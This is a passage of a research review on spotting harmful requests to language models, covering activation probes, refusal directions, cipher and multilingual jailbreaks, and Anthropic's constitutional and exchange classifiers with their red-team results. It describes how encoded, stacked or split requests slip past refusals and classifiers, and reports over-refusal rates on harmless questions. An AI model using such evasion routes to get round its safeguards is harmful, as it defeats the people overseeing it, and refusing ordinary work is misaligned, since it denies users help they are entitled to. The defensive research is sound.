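To train a probe, researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer and one position. They often choose the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request. From a list of activations a, a linear probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training chooses w and b to minimise

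L = −average of [y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. In an invented case with only two activations, a = (3, 1), w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, the weighted total is 2 and p is 0.88. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and requests that lie further along it get higher scores.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it can't decode a substitution code. If it distinguishes harmful coded requests from harmless ones, the model must have decoded them. If a probe trained on English and French also works on reversed text, it can't be relying on the words in its training data. That would suggest the model represents harm similarly in all three forms, provided that the two groups of test requests differ only in whether they are harmful.

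Probes do not always find one direction that works everywhere. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) trained probes to detect attempts to extract private information, and found that the useful directions depended on the context. It may be proper to disclose the same information to a doctor but not to an insurance agent.

### Testing probes on unseen codes

The most impressive result on unseen codes comes from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, Constellation and elsewhere. Its benchmark, CIFR, uses many versions of Llama 3.1 70B, some fine-tuned for ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about proteins, and others fine-tuned to answer harmful requests written in a particular code.

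The researchers trained one probe on activations from four ordinary versions and four coded ones. Three of the training codes replaced each letter with another symbol, and the fourth hid a message in harmless-looking text. They then tested the probe on new requests in three codes it had not seen. For comparison, they asked the fine-tuned model to judge its own input and a separate Claude model to do the same.

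| Test code | Family in training? | Probe | Fine-tuned model | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution with a new alphabet | Yes | 96.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Message hidden in innocuous text | Yes | 99.3% | 88.5% | 80.7% |
| Substitution based on a grid | No | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100% |

OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for openly harmful content, caught almost none of these requests.

Only the grid code came from an unseen family, and it still replaces letters one at a time, as three of the training codes did, so it is closer to a new transformation of a known kind than to a new kind. The researchers dropped two harder codes because the model could not write harmful replies in them, so the results cover only codes that the model could use. They did not combine codes or test an attacker who knows about the probe and tries to avoid it.

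### Detecting harm or detecting code

CIFR does not define harmless use of the encoded versions, so the benchmark has no harmless encoded requests. This makes the high scores hard to interpret.

| | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | Included | Included |
| Code | Missing | Included |

A probe could label all of these correctly by flagging anything that was either coded or harmful in plain English, but it would then flag the coded balloon question too. The coded requests also went only to versions of the model fine-tuned to give harmful answers, so the probe might have detected traces of that fine-tuning rather than anything about the request.

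A high score may mean little here. The two comparison models detected at least 99.7% of the harmful requests in the two substitution codes, but the researchers had explicitly told both to reject encoded messages, so they could have done this without understanding the requests. They did worse when the message was hidden in innocuous text, where the encoding is harder to notice. The probe did well on that code, but it had trained on a similar one in which every example was harmful.

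The effect of adding codes to the training data also has more than one possible explanation. A probe trained only on plain English was poor at detecting harm in unseen codes. Adding one family of codes to its training data raised its accuracy sharply, and adding more families raised it further. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe learned a representation of harm that doesn't depend on the code. This is possible because a probe trained on plain English may rely partly on wording, and coded examples would discourage that. But the same increase would occur if the probe had learned from the first coded examples to classify any coded text as harmful.

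In another experiment, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first 100 directions all separated the two groups perfectly, and some signal remained until about the 300th. They conclude that harm occupies many directions. But plain and coded text differ in so many ways that a probe that detects coded text rather than harm could show the same redundancy.

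They also pushed the model's activations along some of these directions to see whether its behaviour changed. In their examples, a strong push along the leading direction turned a refusal into an answer whichever way they pushed. If the direction represented harm, reversing the push should have reversed the effect, so the push may just have disrupted the model.

Adding harmless requests on the same topics in the same codes would resolve most of this uncertainty. Researchers could then calculate Zhang and colleagues' harm gap from the probe's flags instead of from refusals.

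### Probes that learn wording

Probes can fail badly even when every request is in plain English. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned from one harmful dataset and one harmless one, and scored at least 98% on new requests from the same datasets. On two other collections of harmful requests, no probe detected more than 43.4%. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one collection and 0.4% on the other.

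Scores near zero are far worse than guessing, so the probes had learned a distinction that was reversed in the new data. As in refusal training, the probes could have learned any difference between the two sets of examples. For instance, one harmful dataset consisted of questions, while the harmless one consisted of instructions.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request for how to make a weapon might become one for how to make bread. They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes correctly labelled AdvBench, one of the harmful datasets.

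| Model | Original requests | Harmless versions | Harmless versions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the harmless versions but few of them after rewording, so they had relied largely on phrasing. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple program that counted words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the original datasets, so a probe could score well on those tests without detecting meaning.

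A small neural network probe did no better than a linear probe on the harmless versions, and probes using activations from the first, middle and last layers all did poorly on new datasets.

A probe can fail even if the model does represent harm. When Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly between 96.5% and 100% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. However, they asked only about requests from the original datasets, not about the harmless versions that had revealed the probes' failure, so a model that judged requests by their wording could also have scored well.

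More varied training data should make it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of one dataset. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On two of the harder datasets, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached AUCs of 80% and 81%, much better than the collapse in *False Sense of Security*, although the two measures are not directly comparable. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) also reports that a detector combining signals from several layers does well on unseen benchmarks and generalises better than separate guard models.

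David and Fomin improved their probes by adding a short instruction after the request, asking the model to classify it. This raised the two AUCs to 90% and 91%, and the average by up to about 4 points. In Llama and Gemma, the unexplained labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The experiment shows that a signal can be weak partly because the prompt doesn't require the model to judge the request. The model may form a clearer contrast between requests when it has to choose a category, but the experiment doesn't show that the contrast is harm, and David and Fomin don't claim that it is.

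### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. Researchers initially tended to treat representing harm and refusing as one signal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied the direction that separates a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Deleting this direction disables refusal, as it did in the models that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained, and adding it made a model refuse harmless requests. Researchers could therefore reasonably assume that the direction represented harm.

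*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues, finds that activations reflect harm at the last token of the user's request and the model's decision whether to refuse at the very end of the prompt, after the markers that cue the model to reply. When the model mistakenly answered harmful requests, its activations at the first position resembled those for harmful requests it refused, while its activations at the second resembled those for harmless requests it answered. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only about 0.1, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

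In one test, the two directions affected the model's judgment differently. The researchers asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Pushing its activations along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at "No".

The result for the harm direction is convincing because it made the model say the opposite of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is less clear. When the request was harmful, pushing along the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally would mean that the model now considered the request harmless. The push seems to favour negative answers whatever the question, so the unchanged "No" about the cake is weak evidence that the model's judgment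 stayed the same. When a reader raised a related concern on the forum LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may act by producing words of refusal.

A classifier based on the harm signal identified 75% of requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, which was built to detect harmful requests. The signal stayed largely intact after fine-tuning taught the model to accept harmful requests. But the harm direction varied more between types of harm than the refusal direction did, so a probe trained only on fraud might miss requests about violence. The persuasive requests were also readable, so the classifier's result doesn't show whether the harm signal survives encoding.

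### One refusal direction in many languages

Translation gives clearer evidence that part of the refusal process is independent of form. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless requests from English into 13 languages. Removing the English refusal direction from a model greatly weakened its refusals in the other languages too. Removing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked almost as well. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages.

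Krasnodębska and colleagues restored much of a model's refusal in 12 languages by training it only in English. A refusal direction shared across those languages may explain this, since repairing it in one language should help in the others.

But a shared direction did not produce equal refusal rates. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang, Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones in each language. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is the average of

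(B − A) / (the larger of A and B),

where A is a request's average distance from requests of its own kind and B is its average distance from requests of the other kind. A score near 1 means two clearly separate groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

Llama's score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.23 in Chinese and 0.24 in Thai. Requests that got past the model's refusals lay between the harmful and harmless groups. However, the score is a poor guide to how often the model will refuse. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. The researchers say that Yoruba's harmful requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though they aren't clearly separated from the harmless ones.

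In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three languages that have little training text.

| Language | Compliance | Compliance with the English direction added | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | Not reported | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

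The Belarusian direction transferred well to English. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect in any language, including their own. One would expect this if the model rarely refused in those languages, since the difference between its responses to harmful and harmless requests would then contain little sign of refusal.

Ivanova counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so her count would include confused answers from a model that misread the question. For Belarusian, she reports an attack success rate of 16%, lower than the 24.7% compliance rate. Some of the very high compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik may therefore come from the model misreading harmful requests rather than helping with them. The shared direction is best established for languages that the model reads well, and neither study tested whether it extends to codes.

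### When a model recognises harm and answers anyway

If a model recognises that a request in reversed French is harmful but still answers it, the model needs a stronger connection between recognising harm and refusing, not better recognition. That connection could then apply to every form in which the model recognises harm, including combinations missing from the training data. Strengthening it won't help if the model doesn't recognise the harm.

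In *HARC*, by Chua and colleagues, role-play prompts suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place, while requests reworded by a second model suppressed the harm signal. Requests rewritten as program code activated neither the harm signal nor refusal, and their activations resembled those of harmless requests. As the model wrote its harmful answers, the harm signal returned strongly for the role-play and reworded requests, but too late to stop the answers. It returned only weakly for program code.

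The HARC training method tries to make recognition and refusal occur together. For a harmful request, it minimises

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r),

where h and r measure how closely the activations align with the harm and refusal directions, and m is the desired minimum. If m is 0.5, h is 0.6 and r is 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it because the refusal signal is too weak. For harmless requests, the training penalises any positive alignment with either direction. It applies the same rules to the start of the reply, so that a model that recognises harm late can still stop.

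The table gives the percentage of disguised harmful requests that drew harmful answers.

| Disguise | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama, after HARC | Qwen2.5 7B, before | Qwen, after HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 65.5 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 4.0 |
| Repeated rewording | 47.0 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 14.0 |
| Nested fiction | 24.5 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| Program code | 35.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 34.0 |

HARC worked well on requests disguised in ordinary language and poorly on requests in program code. Chua and colleagues' explanation is that the method can amplify a harm signal but can't create one. In Llama, HARC lowered refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous from 10.9% to 3.5%, so the model did not become safer by refusing more of everything. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised those refusals to 23.9% and increased harmful answers to requests in program code from 35.0% to 45.5%.

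Adding preference training to HARC reduced Llama's harmful answers on program code to 6.0%, but refusals of harmless requests on a second test rose from 8.1% to 19.5%. Chua and colleagues suggest including obfuscated requests when estimating the harm and refusal directions. This would raise the coverage problem again, because someone would have to choose which obfuscations to include. Activation matching, the consistency training that makes a model represent an altered request like the plain one, addresses failures to recognize harm more directly, but it needs the two prompts to share some text.

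A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use a probe to stop its reply, as some companies now do in their products. This would help when the model represents the harm and still answers, but a probe can't detect harm that the model doesn't represent.

### How the training method affects refusal inside a model

The method used to train refusals also affects where and how they arise in the network. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models in three ways: by imitating answers, by imitating answers that begin with reasoning about safety, and by ORPO, a form of preference training. The table shows harmful answers on two tests, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and refusals of harmless questions. Unlike WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT mixes plain, reframed and encoded requests.

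| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, imitation | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
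| Qwen3 8B, imitation | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training gave the fewest harmful answers. Compared with plain imitation, reasoning reduced unnecessary refusals in all three models but barely changed the results on WildJailbreak. The comparison between reasoning and plain imitation is cleaner because both used the same 20,000 prompts, while preference training used a different set of about 11,000.

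The refusal directions produced by imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction produced by reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked around layers 22 to 30 after imitation or preference training, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning training. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a distinct way of computing refusal. A simpler explanation for part of the difference could be that a model trained to reason first has not yet determined whether to refuse when it finishes reading the prompt.

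Nguyen and colleagues also pushed activations towards refusal at different layers. In Gemma with reasoning training, this cut harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points at the layers where the refusal signal was strongest, but by only 5.8 points at the layers with the largest direct effect on the output. They call the more responsive layers "recognition" layers. That name is an interpretation, because they located these layers with a refusal direction, not a separate measure of harm. In Llama, the same kind of push reduced scores on a general knowledge test to near zero.

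Some of the measurements are also unstable. When the researchers ran the same preference-trained Gemma model twice under matched conditions, its decision changed on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

Qwen3 8B resisted role-play and similar framings relatively well but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. Nguyen and colleagues link this to its refusals coming mainly from MLPs, whereas attention plays a larger role in Llama after imitation training. They did not test this explanation by changing where refusal arises and retesting on encoded requests, and a difference in how well the models decode would produce a similar pattern.

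## What deployed safeguards show

Developers can back up a model's own refusals with classifiers, as companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the reply and can cut it off while the model is still writing.

Like the judge in safe-completion training, an output classifier may depend less on the form of the request, because it can assess a plain-English reply without decoding the request. The classifier also keeps working after training ends, which the judge does not. Checking the reply helps less if the reply is also encoded, or makes sense only alongside the request. A classifier that reads both together can handle such replies, but it then depends more on the form of the request.

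The theorems about filters rule out a perfect classifier for every possible input, but they leave open how well one works in practice.

### Training a classifier on combined transformations

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of such a system, which was built to stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In preliminary experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the model on attacks that had worked against it. The resulting refusals did not generalise reliably, for instance from text to computer code, which is one reason the researchers turned to classifiers.

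The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, forbidden subjects included purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones included school chemistry and the chemistry of baking. A model without safety training then wrote requests and replies on each subject. The researchers translated and reworded these examples, changed the instructions around them, and added known attack framings. They also combined these transformations, so the classifiers did not have to generalise from single ones.

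Sharma and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by training classifiers with different numbers of transformations, using a quarter of the full training data. They compared how much harmful material each classifier caught at a fixed rate of false alarms. Adding transformations generally helped, which agrees with the image experiments in which variety improved generalisation. But they varied the number of transformations, not the share of combinations, so the result doesn't show how much the combinations contributed.

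Including harmless examples on the permitted subjects also improved robustness, by more than 40% over using only a general pool of harmless text. A classifier that confuses baking with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and at that threshold it misses more real harm. In the prototype, the researchers transformed harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which should make a classifier less likely to treat every transformation as a sign of danger.

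### Tests by people and by program

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and an estimated 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly all forbidden questions in a subject. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

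That prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance came partly from being too strict for a commercial product.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts against different versions of the system. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate is probably so low because many testers had softened the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate only to 14%. The classifiers provided nearly all the protection on these prompts, as adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2% and adding both reduced it to 0.5%.

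The researchers next built a less strict version for chemical weapons alone and attacked it with a program that stacked framings, ciphers, translations and rewordings. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training. This removed requests that the model couldn't decode, which might otherwise have counted as refusals. They held out 5,681 prompts for testing that used transformations absent from the classifiers' training. Claude's own safety training blocked 14% of these prompts, and the full system blocked over 95%.

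The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. False alarms were more common on questions close to the forbidden subject. The model itself refused 3.6% of users' harmless chemistry questions, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

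The 95% figure is good evidence that broad augmentation can extend to transformations outside the training data. It is weaker evidence for familiar transformations in new combinations, because the researchers did not report results by depth or separate new combinations from new transformations.

The output classifier did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the test was harder for the input classifier because an unfamiliar question can still produce a familiar answer. This supports the argument for judging replies. They add that some of the new attacks damaged the model's answers, which may have made those answers look more suspicious.

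A safeguard that cuts off a reply can act too late if the harmful part appears first. In a run of 10,000 attacks, the system let harmful information through before stopping the reply in 117 cases (1.17%).

### Blocking the code itself

Some of the protection against encoded requests came from rules that applied whatever the message said. The input classifier's instructions were to flag any attempt to teach the model a cipher and any conversation too obscure to understand. Someone who explained a private code and then used it to ask about blowing up a balloon would therefore trigger the safeguard.

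So a high block rate on coded requests does not show that the classifier found harm in them. The false-alarm tests used material such as ordinary conversations and exam questions, and the reported results do not include harmless requests in the same codes as the attacks. Harmless coded requests blocked by the rule would add little to the 0.38-point rise, because few people write to Claude in cipher.

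This may be a reasonable tradeoff for questions about chemical weapons, because hardly anyone has a legitimate need to discuss restricted chemicals in a private code. But a classifier that performs poorly in some human languages could mistake them for codes, and the same rule would then apply to people writing in their own language.

### Judging the question and answer together

The next version of the system was a response to a weakness in the first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that successful attacks divided or disguised harmful content so that neither classifier received enough of it to identify it as harmful. The disguises often made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, where guessing would give 25%. Cunningham and colleagues find little reassurance in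 this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces capability less.

The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request and then keeps checking the reply, together with the request, as the reply grows. This can help with encoded requests because the model often has to reassemble a disguised question before answering it. Part of the decoding then appears in the reply, where the classifier can use it. The researchers used their existing input classifier on the whole exchange, without special training.

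Running an exchange classifier of this size on every token of every reply takes a lot of compute. Later versions therefore used a cascade, in which a lightweight check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in pictures. In Anthropic's final version, the lightweight check is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model being protected. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

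The table compares the four designs. An attack is serious if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Attacks per million queries | Relative cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
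| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is clear, but the evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first design's rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four serious attacks, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer designs together had 8 serious attacks in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the first design. That is more persuasive, although the researchers also changed the payments and half the questions between the second design and the third.

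Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design, and none found an attack that got all eight questions answered at the required level of detail. Such an attack may still exist. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the third design either, but specialists outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Using what the model has already decoded

The probe may have an advantage over a small separate classifier when requests are encoded. It works on the main model's activations, so it can use whatever that model has already decoded.

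Cunningham and colleagues did not test this on codes in particular. They did find that the probe and the separate classifier disagreed more than two separate classifiers did, which suggests that the probe picks up different signals. Combining it with the separate classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The final score is

z = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score),

where a higher score means more evidence of harm. If the classifier gives a disguised exchange −1 and the probe gives it 3, the total is 1.2, so a strong signal from the probe can outweigh the classifier's mistake.

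Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight the error at position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / sum over all positions s of exp(zₛ/τ),

where zₜ is the averaged score and τ is a constant. If an exchange had only two positions, with scores of −3 and 2, and τ were 1, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless without much penalty. The same should help when a model decodes a request gradually and the harm becomes apparent only partway through its reply.

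The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attacks, close to the performance of a fine-tuned classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Since the probe learned from examples about weapons, this result doesn't rule out the reliance on wording that caused other probes to fail on new datasets.

### Decoding before judging

A developer could have one model restate the request in plain language and give the result to a classifier, so that the classifier wouldn't have to read every encoding. Mason and colleagues' image modules worked in this order, but someone had to specify the distortions. A language model could identify the encodings itself.

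Sharma and colleagues used this approach to grade their tests, but not in the safeguard itself. One language model translated encoded replies into plain English, and another then graded them for harmful detail. Li and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B suggests how much the approach might help with refusal. Writing out each coded request in English first cut harmful answers by nearly two-thirds, though the rate stayed well above that for plain requests.

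How well a separate decoder would work depends on what the system does when decoding fails. Let q be the share of requests it decodes correctly, r the share of harmful plain requests that the classifier catches, and u the share of failed decodings that the system blocks anyway. Then

harmful requests blocked = q · r + (1 − q) · u.

Suppose the decoder succeeds on 90% of harmful requests (q) and the classifier catches 98% of those it decodes (r). If the system lets failed decodings through, it blocks 88.2% of harmful requests. If it blocks every failed decoding, as Anthropic's rule about unintelligible text would, it blocks 98.2%. But if the decoder fails equally often on harmless requests and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of those it decodes, blocking failed decodings also raises false alarms from 0.9% to 10.9%. With a perfect decoder, the system would block 98% of harmful requests and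 wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones under either rule.

Incomplete decoding is sometimes easy to notice. If the decoder undoes the reversal in the balloon question but leaves the French, the system can recognize the French and either translate it or use a classifier that works on French text. But if an unfamiliar code is inside another code, the decoder might remove the outer layer and treat the remaining text as meaningless.

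A decoder that changes the meaning is more dangerous, because its output looks like an ordinary request. It might shorten "Is this a phishing email?" to "phishing email", which makes a harmless question look suspicious. It could also leave out a harmful detail and make a harmful request look harmless. To catch changes of meaning when building their test set, Sharma and colleagues compared answers to each transformed prompt with answers to the original, and discarded prompts whose answers no longer matched. A deployed safeguard can't run that check because it doesn't have the original prompt.

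The decoder's own safety training could also stop it from decoding a request, as apparently happened when Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to decode some harmful texts for Maskey and colleagues. A system could treat such a refusal as a warning, but it would first have to distinguish the refusal from a failure to read the code.

### Measurements on current models

Newer models have more elaborate safeguards, but their developers usually report robustness to all kinds of attack combined. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's cybersecurity safeguards as about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1 and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also says that Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin while it works to reduce false alarms. This description could fit a safeguard that interprets encoded requests or one that blocks most of them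 without interpreting them.

The same document shows why a whole system's results can't be used to measure how reliably the model inside it refuses. When tested as a software agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and the company can offer Fable to everyone because of its strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

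OpenAI's claim for GPT-6 Astra is more relevant to trained refusal. OpenAI says that new safety training made the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It bases this on offline tests and on attacks by internal and external testers. This improvement could come from better resistance to role-play or persuasion, with no change in how the model handles requests encoded in several ways at once.

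Stronger safeguards can again mean more interference with harmless work. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Because the safeguards could also obstruct harmless work, OpenAI let users retry blocked prompts on less capable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the first Fable model triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

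Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that, in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked one particular technique, the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. Anthropic knew the technique when it built the classifier, so the result shows success at the easiest level of novelty, new requests under a known transformation.

Evaluators test language separately more often than any other form of re-encoding, but those tests do not always measure safety. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for classifying content, on general knowledge questions in 14 languages, where it matched the ordinary gpt-oss models. OpenAI notes that this does not directly test classification. The scores measure decoding ability, and Li and colleagues' models lost their refusals in code while keeping most of that ability. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2,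 Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) assesses safety in 18 languages and lists this separately from its tests with established jailbreaks. Separate scores for the two would not reveal how a model handles a translated jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). It reports that the institute's staff found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For biological misuse, however, finding one took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. This comparison covers only two models and doesn't show which forms of request became harder to use.

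### Which combinations were new to the system?

Paid attackers can find weaknesses that laboratory experiments with a fixed list of transformations would miss, because they choose and combine their own transformations and change tactics when something fails. They also test commercial models, which are far more capable than the small networks whose training researchers can fully control.

Nobody outside the company knows which combinations of encodings the system was trained on. Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details of their method for security reasons. If the system blocks a harmful request in reversed French, a tester therefore can't tell whether it generalised, was trained on that combination, or blocks any text that looks odd. A successful attack is easier to interpret because it exposes a failure whatever the training data contained. Once the developer adds that attack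 to the training data, though, blocking it is no longer evidence of generalisation.

Anthropic can tell these cases apart without publishing its data. It already had transformations that it could stack, a record of which ones it had used in training, and a way to discard prompts that the model couldn't answer. It could keep some combinations of familiar transformations out of training, then publish the block rates and false alarms for those combinations by the number of transformations stacked.
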